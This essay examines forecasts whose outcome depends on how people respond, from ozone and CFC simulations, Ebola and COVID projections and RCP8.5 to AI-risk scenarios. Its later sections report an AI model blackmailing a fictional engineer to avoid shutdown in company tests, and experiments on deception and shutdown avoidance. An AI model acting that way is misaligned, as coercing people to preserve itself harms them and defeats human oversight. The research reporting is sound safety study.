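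In 1985 chlorine from CFCs was only one of several explanations for the Antarctic ozone hole. Some scientists thought that changing winds were bringing ozone-poor air into the region. In August and September 1987 researchers flew a high-altitude aircraft from Chile into the hole and found that ozone dropped sharply where chlorine monoxide rose. They announced the first results two weeks after governments had signed a treaty to limit CFCs. So the governments acted before scientists had settled what caused the hole, which was the most alarming evidence of ozone loss, and they relied on advice from scientists whose models had failed to predict it.

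### What the Montreal Protocol required

The Montreal Protocol, a treaty adopted on September 16, 1987, required richer countries to freeze their production and use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut them to 80% and finally 50% of those levels before the end of the century. Poorer countries had ten more years. Members also had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

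These cuts would not have been enough, because CFCs last so long that halving emissions would only have slowed the build-up of chlorine. But the treaty let its members tighten the rules as the evidence improved. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 required richer countries to stop making CFCs by 1996, and poorer countries followed by 2010, with help from a common fund. Every country has ratified the treaty. In November 2026, the UN's Ozone Secretariat reported that the treaty's members had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. They had also agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, with $360 million in new contributions and the rest carried over from earlier years.

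### Modelling a world that did nothing

There is no second Earth that ignored the warning, so researchers have to simulate one. Newman and colleagues used a model in which the chemistry, temperature and winds of the stratosphere all affect one another. This matters because ozone warms the air around it, so losing ozone changes the weather in ways that can destroy more of it. They compared several runs of the model:

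- One run used the chemical levels that people had measured up to 2004, to check whether the model could reproduce the past. It did so fairly well, though its Antarctic winters were too cold and it had slightly too much ozone overall.
- Another continued to the end of the century with the levels expected under the treaty.
- A third kept chlorine at its 1960 level.
- In the "world avoided" run, production of CFCs and similar chemicals grew by 3% a year from 1974.

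In the "world avoided" simulation, the world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020. By 2040 the global average was below 220 Dobson units, the threshold that defines an ozone hole. By 2065 the loss had reached 67%, leaving less than 110 units, compared with more than 300 in the simulation with the treaty. The UV index at noon in summer reached 30 in cities like Washington, where scientists already call 10 extreme. According to NASA, people there would have burned in five minutes.

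The researchers were surprised that in the simulated 2050s, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics fell almost to zero within about six years. The air there had become cold enough for the kind of clouds that now form near the poles. Richard Stolarski, a team member who had studied ozone since the 1970s, cautioned that "the quantities may not be absolutely correct".

Garcia, Kinnison and Marsh (2012), in *"World avoided" simulations with the Whole Atmosphere Community Climate Model*, repeated the exercise with a separate model and found a global collapse of about the same size at about the same time. Switching off the reactions on cloud particles in the tropics delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Because their model included the deep ocean, they could also estimate the effect on climate. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and by 2070 in the simulation the extra warming had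 contributed to a rise of more than 2°C in the tropics and 6°C in the Arctic since the start of the century.

The agreement between the models is good evidence of how the atmosphere would respond to a given amount of chlorine, but not of how much chlorine there would have been, which both studies assumed. Garcia and colleagues assumed growth of 3.5% a year from 1985, which produced about the same amount by mid-century as in the earlier study.

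### Would CFC use have kept growing?

A growth rate of 3% sounds modest. CFC production had been growing by 12–17% a year before 1974, and NASA gives 3% as the rate in the late 1980s, just before regulation. But small differences become enormous over 91 years:

| Growth per year from 1974 | Production in 2020 (1974 = 1) | Production in 2065 (1974 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 2% | 2.5 | 6.1 |
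| 3% | 3.9 | 14.7 |

The 17% loss therefore requires about a fourfold increase in production, which is easy to believe because people were getting richer and buying refrigerators and air conditioners. The 67% loss requires almost a fifteenfold increase.

Newman and colleagues admit that nobody can predict how high CFC levels would have gone. They suggest treating the simulation as a range of levels to choose from, each with its own ozone loss. For example, the 17% loss occurred when the upper stratosphere held about 9 parts per billion of chlorine, two and a half times what satellites measured in 2006. The growth rate mostly determines when the world would have reached that level. With 3% growth, it was about 2019. An earlier simulation by Michael Prather and colleagues assumed faster growth and reached it in about 2002.

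Chlorine would have kept rising for a long time even if production had stopped growing. The most durable of the main CFCs, CFC-12, has a lifetime of about 100 years. If people release the same amount every year, the atmosphere holds about 39 years' worth of emissions after 50 years and about 63 after 100. So a critic who argues that the danger would have gone away without restrictions has to assume that production would have fallen a lot.

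Some of that might have happened without a treaty. After the 1974 warning, many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. World production of the two main CFCs fell for several years, then started rising again because demand grew for their use in refrigeration, foam and electronics cleaning. In March 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs, after a scientific panel linked them to ozone losses outside Antarctica too. This suggests that evidence alone could persuade a company to act, though by then DuPont also knew that the treaty would create a market for substitutes.

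The "world avoided" scenario has no warning in 1974, and so none of the boycotts, national bans or treaty that followed. The difference between this scenario and the real world is therefore the combined effect of all four. Crediting the whole difference to the treaty would be a mistake, but it is roughly the right measure of what the warning achieved.

The simulation also assumes that nobody responds later. People would very probably not have kept making more CFCs every year while two-thirds of the ozone disappeared. The 67% is best read as a baseline forecast, and the likely loss without a treaty is smaller.

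Garcia and colleagues simulated a late response in which all emissions stopped in 2057. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics recovered quickly, because the chemicals that destroy it there are short-lived. One of them, methyl chloroform, fell by 93% in 13 years, but CFC-12 fell by only 12%. The polar losses and much of the warming lasted until the simulation ended in 2070. If people had waited until the harm was obvious, much of it would have continued for decades.

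Simulations of shorter periods give less dramatic results but are harder to dispute. In 2015, Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that without the treaty, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013, and a deep hole would also have opened over the Arctic in the unusually cold winter of 2011.

### Two very different years

The ozone hole still opens every spring, but in 2025 it was one of the smallest in decades. The World Meteorological Organization's September bulletin ranks it as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026). At its worst, about 36.7 million tons of ozone were missing, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010.

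In 2026 the ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. It covered an average of 9.6 million square miles between September 7 and October 13, more than twice the area of the United States, according to the American agency NOAA (2026).

The weather can explain the change, but chlorine can't, because its level in the stratosphere falls by only about 1% a year. Each winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps cold air over Antarctica. Waves of air from below usually disturb the vortex, but they were weak in August and September 2026, so it stayed large and a wider area was cold enough for the clouds to form. The Ozone Secretariat points out that although the hole was wide, more ozone was left inside it than in the worst years of the early 2000s.

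The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of the treaty's success, overstating it in 2025 and understating it in 2026. A better measure is how much larger the hole would have been in the same weather with more chlorine. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 study, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger, or roughly 10% to 20%, if the chemicals had still been at their peak level of 2000. This difference is much smaller than in the world avoided, but the estimate uses a chlorine level that scientists measured, so nobody has to guess how fast the industry would have grown.

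Newman also says that the hole has been forming later in the season in recent years, which is a sign of healing, though the 2025 losses began rather early. The trend in ozone-depleting chemicals is much steadier. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that since about 2000 their levels have fallen roughly a third of the way back to where they were before the hole appeared. A 99.5% phase-out has achieved only a third of the recovery because it stopped new production of CFCs but did not remove those already in the atmosphere.

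Scientists review this evidence for the treaty's members every four years. According to the 2022 review, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The executive summary of the next review, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

The 2022 dates are conditional forecasts that assume current policies continue. The treaty lets factories use ozone-depleting chemicals as ingredients for other products because its members believed that only about 0.5% would leak, an assumption that has turned out to be wrong. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, argue that these emissions are slowing the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) puts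 the possible delay, including the effect of space debris, at up to a decade.

### Why the case is stronger than for Y2K

Tests before 2000 proved that the date fault was real, but nobody could say how much damage it would have done. With ozone, researchers measured the chemical reactions in the laboratory, then found the same reactions over Antarctica. They also saw production of ozone-depleting chemicals fall, then chlorine in the stratosphere peak and begin to decline about as fast as models had projected under the treaty. Ozone outside the polar regions stopped falling at about the same time.

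If CFCs had been harmless, there would have been no particular reason for ozone to level off when it did. The timing might still have been a coincidence, because ozone varies a great deal from year to year. Steinbrecht (2026) notes that the slow decline of the chemicals has had little effect on this variation. Carbon dioxide also cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the destruction of ozone there. Some of the recovery at that height is therefore due to climate change and would have occurred even if chlorine had merely stopped rising.

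An accidental experiment suggests that the treaty helped reduce CFC levels. In 2018, scientists reported that the amount of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, was falling more slowly than expected. Others traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions dropped again after the discovery. The monitoring was thus good enough to catch people breaking the treaty, which makes it hard to argue that CFC levels would have fallen just as fast without it.

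Some people still doubt that the ozone hole was ever a serious problem, because they no longer hear about it. In July 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh asked on Twitter whether people remembered being told for years to panic about the hole, until everyone suddenly stopped mentioning it. Many replied that nobody mentions it because we fixed it.

Both sides are wrong about the hole. We have not yet fixed it, and in 2026 it was bigger than in any of the previous ten years. The replies are closer to the truth about the danger, because the treaty did stop the hole from getting steadily worse. The lack of news is poor evidence for Walsh's suspicion, since newspapers would lose interest in a real danger that was shrinking by 1% a year as well as in an imaginary one.

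## What forecasts of epidemics, climate and AI assumed about the response

The simulation in which two-thirds of the world's ozone disappears makes sense only if readers know it assumes that people keep making more CFCs every year. Anyone who forecasts an epidemic, the climate or the effects of AI also has to assume something about what people will do. Epidemiologists usually state their assumptions, though newspapers may leave them out. AI forecasters' assumptions are often hard to find.

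### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

By the end of August 2014, the World Health Organization had counted 3,685 cases of Ebola in West Africa. The next month, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014). It projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by January 20, 2015, if there were no additional interventions or changes in community behavior. The estimate rose to 1.4 million on the assumption that there might be 2.5 actual cases for each reported one. The New York Times put the 1.4 million in its headline without the condition about interventions and behavior.

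Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported roughly 19,000 cases by late January 2015, so the projection of 550,000 was almost 30 times too high. This comparison is fairer than one between the 1.4 million and the about 28,600 cases that West African countries reported in the whole epidemic, which would make the projection look 50 times too high. Only the 1.4 million includes an allowance for unreported cases, and the 28,600 includes cases from Guinea and from more than another year of the epidemic.

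The missing condition was that there would be no additional interventions and no changes in how communities behaved. The model already included some response, starting with 10% of patients in treatment units and another 8% at home with some precautions. The paper also gave forecasts for a stronger response. If about 70% of patients were in one of those two settings by late December, the epidemic would be almost over by January 20. New cases would peak at 1,335 a day if the expansion of treatment units began on September 23, at 4,178 if it began a month later, and at more than 10,000 if it began two months later.

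Governments had already promised much of this help, and Meltzer and colleagues wrote that as it arrived, the higher projections would "become very unlikely". CDC's *Questions and Answers* for the public repeated this condition. The trade magazine Infection Control Today reported that the figures left out the American relief effort and did "not reflect current conditions". People who read past the headline had a fair chance of understanding the forecast.

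A modest error in the growth rate, rather than the response, could account for a large part of the gap. The projected rise from 8,000 cases at the end of September to 550,000 on January 20 requires about six doublings in 112 days, or one every 18 days. If each doubling had taken 30 days, the total would have been about 106,000. Meltzer and colleagues had tested the model on about two weeks of new data, in which it was 9% too high for Liberia and 7% too low for Sierra Leone. They suggested that three months might be a more suitable limit for such projections, but extrapolated for nearly five months.

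The model projected 8,000 cases by September 30, but the two countries had reported about 6,000. Few of the promised treatment units had opened by then. Either the growth rate in the model was too high, or people were already changing their behaviour, or crowded clinics were missing more cases than before.

In Liberia, new cases were falling before most of the foreign treatment units were ready. The New York Times later reported that the 11 units built by the American military had treated a total of 28 Ebola patients. Liberians had meanwhile changed how they buried the dead and cared for the sick. These changes were also a response, but the American projection did little to cause them. A rival model, *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia*, did allow hospital admissions, safe burials and the exposure of health workers to change over time.

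CDC's *Questions and Answers* (January 2015) attributed the new, lower estimates to treatment units, home care kits, education and changes in behaviour. All of these probably helped, but the document doesn't mention that the original curve may have been too steep.

### COVID-19 and Report 9

The most famous forecast of the COVID-19 pandemic came from Imperial College London on March 16, 2020. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Report 9*, assumed that each infected person would at first infect about 2.4 others, and that 0.9% of infections would be fatal. They then estimated deaths in Great Britain and the United States under different responses:

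| Assumed response | Deaths in Great Britain | Deaths in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| None, and nobody changes their behaviour | 510,000 | 2.2 million |
| Mitigation: isolate the sick, quarantine their households, keep over-70s apart | about 250,000 | 1.1–1.2 million |
| Suppression: distancing for everyone, on and off for two years, with other measures | 8,700–98,000 | no figure |

The figure in the first row, 510,000 deaths, made the news. Ferguson and colleagues had called its condition "unlikely" and thought people would very probably change their behaviour without orders, so it was not their overall forecast. But it left out the extra deaths that would follow when hospitals ran out of room. The mitigation figures left them out too. They were calculated as if every patient would get treatment, even though demand for intensive care would be at least eight times the supply.

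Nine days later, after Britain had locked down, Neil Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that British deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000. He was now using the third row of the table instead of the first, because government policy had changed. Several commentators said he had slashed his forecast, and he had to explain publicly that his view of the virus was the same as before.

The forecast of 20,000 deaths assumed the policy Britain adopted, so it can be fairly tested against the outcome. It was too low, as the United Kingdom had recorded more than 40,000 deaths by the end of July. Ferguson told MPs in June that locking down a week earlier would have at least halved the death toll.

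We can also check some of the figures behind the 510,000. A large antibody survey of English adults that summer, also run from Imperial, found that about 6% had been infected and that about 0.9% of infections had been fatal. The assumption about deadliness was therefore about right. The big difference was in the number of infections, since *Report 9* projected that 81% of the population would catch the virus if nobody did anything.

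The lockdown did not necessarily prevent the rest. Another Imperial team estimated in June 2020 that measures across 11 European countries had averted about 3.1 million deaths, but its model attributed changes in the spread of the virus almost entirely to government measures, even though people had started staying at home before their governments told them to. In April 2020, researchers adapted the Imperial approach to Sweden, which kept most shops, restaurants and primary schools open. They forecast tens of thousands of deaths by July under that policy, and about 5,500 people died. Their model seems to have badly underestimated how much people would protect themselves. For the same reason, the 510,000 deaths forecast in *Report 9* look too high even as an estimate of what would have happened if the government had done nothing, though the report had warned of this uncertainty.

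Later death totals are harder to compare with the projections, because by then there were vaccines and variants that spread much faster than the original virus. By March 2022 the United Kingdom had recorded over 160,000 deaths, more than any of the suppression figures. The United States had recorded over 950,000, which was not far below the mitigation figure, though probably by coincidence.

Some critics suspected that the tables came from faulty software. Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon released files in *CovidSim Report 9* that reproduce the tables, and an independent code check certified the files. This is good evidence that the program produces the published numbers, but it isn't evidence about how people will behave, such as whether Swedes will go to restaurants.

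### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

Climate scientists can't forecast warming without knowing future emissions, so they run their models on several standard scenarios. In 2011 they published a set of four, called Representative Concentration Pathways. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it produces by 2100. It assumes a large population, slow technological progress, heavy coal use and no climate policy, and it leads to warming of more than 4°C above pre-industrial levels.

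Researchers and journalists often called RCP8.5 "business as usual", and so did the paper that introduced it. The phrase can mean a world without climate policy, which is a baseline forecast, or the world we are heading for, and the two are easy to confuse. RCP8.5 was a poor choice for either. Its emissions were at about the 90th percentile of published no-policy scenarios, and by the time the label was common, many countries had climate policies.

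Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (*Nature*, 2020) that RCP8.5 requires coal use to rise about fivefold by the end of the century, possibly to more than anyone could mine. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming, and that people who treat the worst case as the most likely one make worse plans. They also wrote that coal use had probably peaked in 2013. It has since passed that level, but is still far from five times as high.

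Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 the same year. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the scenario's, and that the scenario was still the best match for likely emissions up to 2050. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match relied on land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were heading lower. Both sides can be right about the periods they focus on, because the scenarios are close together for the first few decades and the implausible coal use comes mostly later. RCP8.5 may also be worth studying as a bad outcome, because warming could release more carbon from soils and forests than models project.

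Detlef van Vuuren's team, which designed the newest scenarios, has dropped emissions that high. The team judges them implausible because renewable energy has become cheap, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have stayed below the old path. The assumed response is much more explicit in the new set. Countries weaken their climate policies in the "High" scenario and roughly keep their current ones in the "Medium" scenario.

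Those reasons include both a successful response and a mistaken forecast. Subsidies in Germany and factories in China helped make solar panels cheap, and the warnings were partly responsible for the subsidies. The fivefold rise in coal use was unlikely from the start, whatever anyone did about the climate. The change doesn't show that the danger was imaginary, since the United Nations estimated in 2025 that current policies would still lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century.

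### What AI forecasts assume about the response

*AI 2027*, a scenario whose writers hoped it would not come true, includes a response to the danger in its plot. Late in the story, a committee learns that the leading company's newest AI may be working against the company. In one ending the company races ahead and everyone dies, and in the other it slows down and humanity survives. The two endings are something like a pair of conditional forecasts, but the writers gave no probability for the committee's choice. They also said that the slowdown ending was not a recommendation, and left recommendations for later.

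In July 2026, 15 months after *AI 2027* was published, the same group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group wanted to slow research, make AI companies more open and spread power among more companies and countries. Axios also reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*.

The group has revised its dates several times. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* accepted a correction from a pseudonymous critic, whom the group paid $500. The correction would have moved the median date for a superhuman programmer back by about nine months. For the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group looked at surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated how much AI sped up their coding. The estimates had risen from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. These revisions came from fixing the model and from new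 evidence about AI. If a date moves later because of a correction to a spreadsheet, the change isn't evidence that the warning slowed anything down, and critics can't fairly call it an excuse for a disaster that didn't happen when predicted.

Yudkowsky and Soares state one condition of their forecast in the title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book they add a second, that the builders use "anything remotely like current techniques". They want an international halt, which would keep the first condition from being met. Better methods would keep the second from being met. Since they think extinction is close to certain if both conditions hold, nearly all the uncertainty in their forecast is about what people will do.

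Surveys usually don't specify what respondents should assume about efforts to prevent the outcome. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5%, or 10% when the question mentioned human inability to control AI. Neither version specified what to assume about regulation. Two researchers could both answer 10% even if one thought a treaty would remove most of the danger and the other thought it would make no difference. Nobody can tell from the 10% figure which view is more typical.

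Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, thinks we are on pace for a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Christiano also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. "On pace" describes the current course, which he wants a pause to change.

### How much time a delay would buy

The AI Futures Project has also started forecasting the effects of particular responses. At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that the company would delay training its next large model by six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

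The number is so small because the delay affects one training run while research continues. Lifland expected a larger effect from a waiting period, which would require a company to wait after finishing each new model before using it for AI research. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, and Amodei suggested that the law might require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives similar estimates for superintelligence.

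| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's own model, so they support each other less than they seem to. Lifland says the distributions are wide and that the model somewhat underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland also generously assumed that the longer waiting period would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

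These forecasts are useful because they state the response precisely enough for someone to disagree with them. They estimate only the length of the delay, so a reader who wants to know how much safer it makes us has to work that out separately. A two-day delay is worth little in itself, but six weeks of work on security could be worth more, and so could showing rivals that a leading company is willing to wait.

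Lifland also forecasts a danger and campaigns against it without contradiction. In the post, Lifland calls for pausing AI research as soon as possible, then trying to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If China is determined to race regardless, Lifland would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. The plan includes a different forecast for each response China might give.

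### Do stories about dangerous AI make AI dangerous?

Language models learn from text that includes warnings about AI. If a model learns from these warnings that AI systems deceive people, it might deceive people too, which would make the warnings self-fulfilling. An epidemic forecast can't be self-fulfilling in this way, because a virus doesn't learn from what people write about it.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training small models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The models differed only in their training text about AI. For two of them, about 1% of the text consisted of artificial documents in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. The researchers then asked the models thousands of two-choice questions in which one answer involved something like deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. They based one question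 on a passage in *AI 2027* in which an AI designs its successor. The table shows how often the models chose the bad answer.

| What the model read | Questions that the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

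The good stories had a large effect that carried over to questions they did not cover, while the bad stories had a small effect that did not carry over. A model that picked answers at random would score 50%, so a score of 51% is little evidence that the model was set on behaving badly. Removing text about AI helped, but the filter removed nearly a tenth of all documents, including science fiction and general discussion of AI, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing warnings.

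Companies train their models further before releasing them. After a simple version of this further training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good stories chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad stories also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it had learned to recognise the behaviour that the later training discouraged. But some of the harm lasted when the researchers added the bad stories only near the end of the first stage of training. They trained each model only once, because of the cost, and their tests measure what a model picks on a quiz.

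OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a test of the same documents on a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 good documents, one on as many bad ones and one on neither, then taught all three to reason. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, both kinds of document left the model as well behaved as before or better. When the copies acted as agents, using tools to carry out tasks, their behavior did not differ significantly on average. On one test, the copy trained on documents about bad AI behaved better than the one trained on documents about good AI, and the researchers had no good explanation.

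Anthropic's evidence suggests that portrayals of harmful AI can contribute to harmful behavior in AI models. In the company's tests, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down in up to 96% of runs. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model's later training had not covered such situations, so it fell back on what it had learned in its initial training about how AI behaves. They thought this came "most likely" from science fiction. The Next Web (2026) quoted a firmer statement in which the company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil".

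Anthropic researchers found that a model behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, which fits their explanation. They also trained models on fictional stories about admirable AI and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, which together cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. *Teaching Claude why*, the public version of the work, reports that no Claude model has blackmailed anyone in this test since Claude Haiku 4.5.

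This is good evidence that better stories help, but weaker evidence that bad stories caused the problem, because a remedy can work without addressing the cause. Training on conversations in which Claude advises people about ethical dilemmas also worked very well. To show that science fiction caused the problem, somebody would have to remove it from the training data and train the model again.

Training documents can also lead a model to treat people as exploitative. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the Qwen3-32B model on documents that described the same uses of AI but gave the users different motives. In some copies' documents, people mostly used AI to exploit others. These copies then played a game in which they could send money to another player, who could return some of it. Out of $10, they sent 8 cents to a person with a record of cheating and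 $7.19 to a random device with the same record. When one such copy shared a resource with four ordinary copies, the group used up the resource in all 15 trials.

Belief shifts appeared even when these documents made up only 1% of the training text. Training on text about misbehaving AI did not have the same effect. A company that publishes reports on how criminals misuse its chatbot might therefore have as much reason to worry about self-fulfilling text as someone who writes about AI turning against humans. However, Kumar and colleagues used large quantities of artificial text with a single message, while real reports on AI use mostly describe ordinary tasks such as writing emails.

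Quantity matters for warnings as well. The AI Futures Project argued that anything it writes is a negligible share of training data. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the bad stories in the main stage of training came to about 5 billion tokens, or pieces of words, which is equivalent to 100,000 short books of 50,000 tokens each. One scenario will not have that effect, even if a great many people write about it. The AI Futures Project also replied that if the problem proved serious, companies should clean up their training data, because nobody could get the whole world to stop discussing AI alignment. The experiments support cleaning up the data, and suggest that adding good examples works better than removing bad ones.

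### Do warnings speed up the race?

Human readers may be the bigger problem. Someone who warns that AI could kill everyone is also saying that AI will soon be extraordinarily powerful, and a reader may believe only the second claim. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever people can.) Altman said he had got many people interested in AGI, helped the AI company DeepMind find funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

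Governments might react in the same way. When a New York Times columnist asked Vance about *AI 2027* in May 2025, Vance worried that if America paused, China might not. A race with China drives the plot of *AI 2027*, so his worry fits the story, but it is an argument for developing AI faster.

This possibility changes the arithmetic of a warning. Suppose the risk is 30% if nobody responds and 10% if people do, and the chance of a response is 20%. The overall risk is then 26%. A warning doubles the chance of a response to 40%, but it also encourages companies to race, which raises the risk without a response to 36%. The overall risk is now

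0.6 × 36% + 0.4 × 10% = 25.6%

so the warning has achieved almost nothing. If it had raised the risk without a response to 40%, it would have done harm.

Nobody knows the real figures. Altman was well placed to know, but he is only one person and was teasing an opponent when he gave his account. We also can't observe how the 2010s would have gone without Yudkowsky. Companies have many reasons to race that are unrelated to warnings, including money. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, who both helped found OpenAI, added comments in support.

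## How to word a forecast that depends on the response

Forecasters can choose which numbers to publish and how to explain them, but they can't control how companies, governments or newspapers react to a warning. Some philosophers of science would publish only conditional forecasts. Others would also predict how people will react and publish one overall figure. A few writers would describe the disaster as though it were certain, because they think nothing milder will make people act.

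### Conditional, overall or both

*Performative Paternalism* (Ortmann 2025) describes Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard's case for conditional forecasts, which they call *projections*. They argue that an epidemiologist should tell a government how many people would die with and without a lockdown, and let the government judge whether the lockdown is worth its drawbacks. Scientists who publish a frightening figure to change behaviour have made that judgement for everyone.

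This works well when one council or one patient makes the decision, but less well when the outcome depends on a crowd. Ortmann gives the example of an economist who announces that a bank will collapse if 10% of its customers withdraw their money. No single customer decides whether 10% withdraw, so each has to guess what the others will do. If the economist keeps repeating the announcement on television, customers may become so nervous that 5% is enough to start a run, in which case the publicity has made a true statement false.

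The economist could add "if customers stay as calm as they are now". That would make the statement accurate again, but a customer would still need an overall forecast to know what the others are likely to do.

To forecast an epidemic in a way that accounts for the public's response, modellers can add a term for how people change their behaviour after reading the predicted number of cases, then look for a self-consistent prediction, one that stays accurate after people react to it. A hospital ordering beds needs this kind of forecast because it has to treat the patients who actually arrive. Ortmann objects that the necessary data often don't exist, and that the improved model may change people's behaviour in some new way. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi has argued that the choice of forecast also has moral consequences. In the earlier example, an accurate forecast of 40% left people in more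 danger than a false one of 60%, so a forecaster who publishes the 40% puts accuracy ahead of some people's safety, perhaps rightly.

An overall forecast can also send help to the wrong people. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes*, argue that people who allocate help should usually predict counterfactual outcomes instead of actual ones. Suppose a hospital gives extra care to patients with weak hearts, and few of them die. If it then judges need by the death rate, these patients will look safe, and it may give their extra care to other patients.

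For most warnings, it is best to publish both kinds of forecast, so that people who can act know what their action would achieve and everyone else knows what to expect. The drawbacks are that readers have more to take in and a newspaper can still pick out the most alarming number.

### Prophecies of doom

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas defended people who predict disaster. He argued for a "heuristics of fear", which *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) explains as giving gloomy predictions about new technology and the environment more weight than hopeful ones. Jonas wrote that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". He thought it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists later because things had turned out well, since "to have been wrong may have been their merit."

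The word "may" matters because an alarmist can also be wrong through carelessness. But the passage doesn't require anyone to lie. Jonas's prophet could publish an honest baseline forecast and be delighted when people acted on it.

Elsewhere in the book, Jonas does suggest that saving the environment might require a benign tyranny or a "noble lie", Plato's term for a falsehood told to the public for its own good. The critic Marianna Gensabella Furnari calls this self-contradictory, because it forces on people a responsibility they should accept freely. Dinneen replies that Jonas meant these suggestions to frighten readers into changing by choice while they still can. If so, Jonas was warning about tyranny instead of recommending it. But readers who learn that a writer says alarming things for effect will reasonably wonder about the writer's other alarming statements.

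The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy developed Jonas's idea into what he calls *enlightened doomsaying*. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he retells a parable by Günther Anders about Noah, who is tired of predicting a flood that nobody takes seriously. Noah puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only someone mourning a wife or a beloved child may wear. A crowd asks who has died. He tells them that many people have, and that they themselves are the dead. They ask when this happened, and he answers, "Tomorrow." That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and says, "Let me help you build an ark, so that it may become false."

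Dupuy thinks people often fail to act because they don't believe what they know. His *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse* gives the example of the philosopher Henri Bergson, to whom the First World War seemed both probable and impossible until the day it came. If we picture the future as a tree with many branches, we can always hope to be on a safe one. Dupuy accepts that, on this ordinary picture, a warning meant to prevent a disaster is a baseline forecast rather than a prediction in the strict sense. But he thinks a merely possible future is not enough to make anyone act.

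Dupuy therefore asks us to treat the future as fixed and look back at the present from a time after the disaster. He calls this *projected time*. His model is French economic planning, which tried to produce a picture of the future attractive enough for people to want and believable enough for them to bring about. Dupuy wants a picture so repulsive that people will prevent what it shows. He admits that this seems to refute itself, because if people prevent the disaster, it was never the fixed future.

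Dupuy's solution is to add the words "barring an accident". The picture of the future then includes a small probability, ε, that prevention fails. Dupuy claims that prevention works with probability 1 − ε *because* there is this chance of failure, and that it would not work if ε were zero. He also insists that the future somehow contains both success and failure, like a particle in two states at once in quantum mechanics, and that they are not separate branches.

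People who keep a danger under control need to remember that it is still there. An engineer can make this point without a new theory of time by saying, "The risk is 60% if we stop maintaining the dam and 1% if we carry on."

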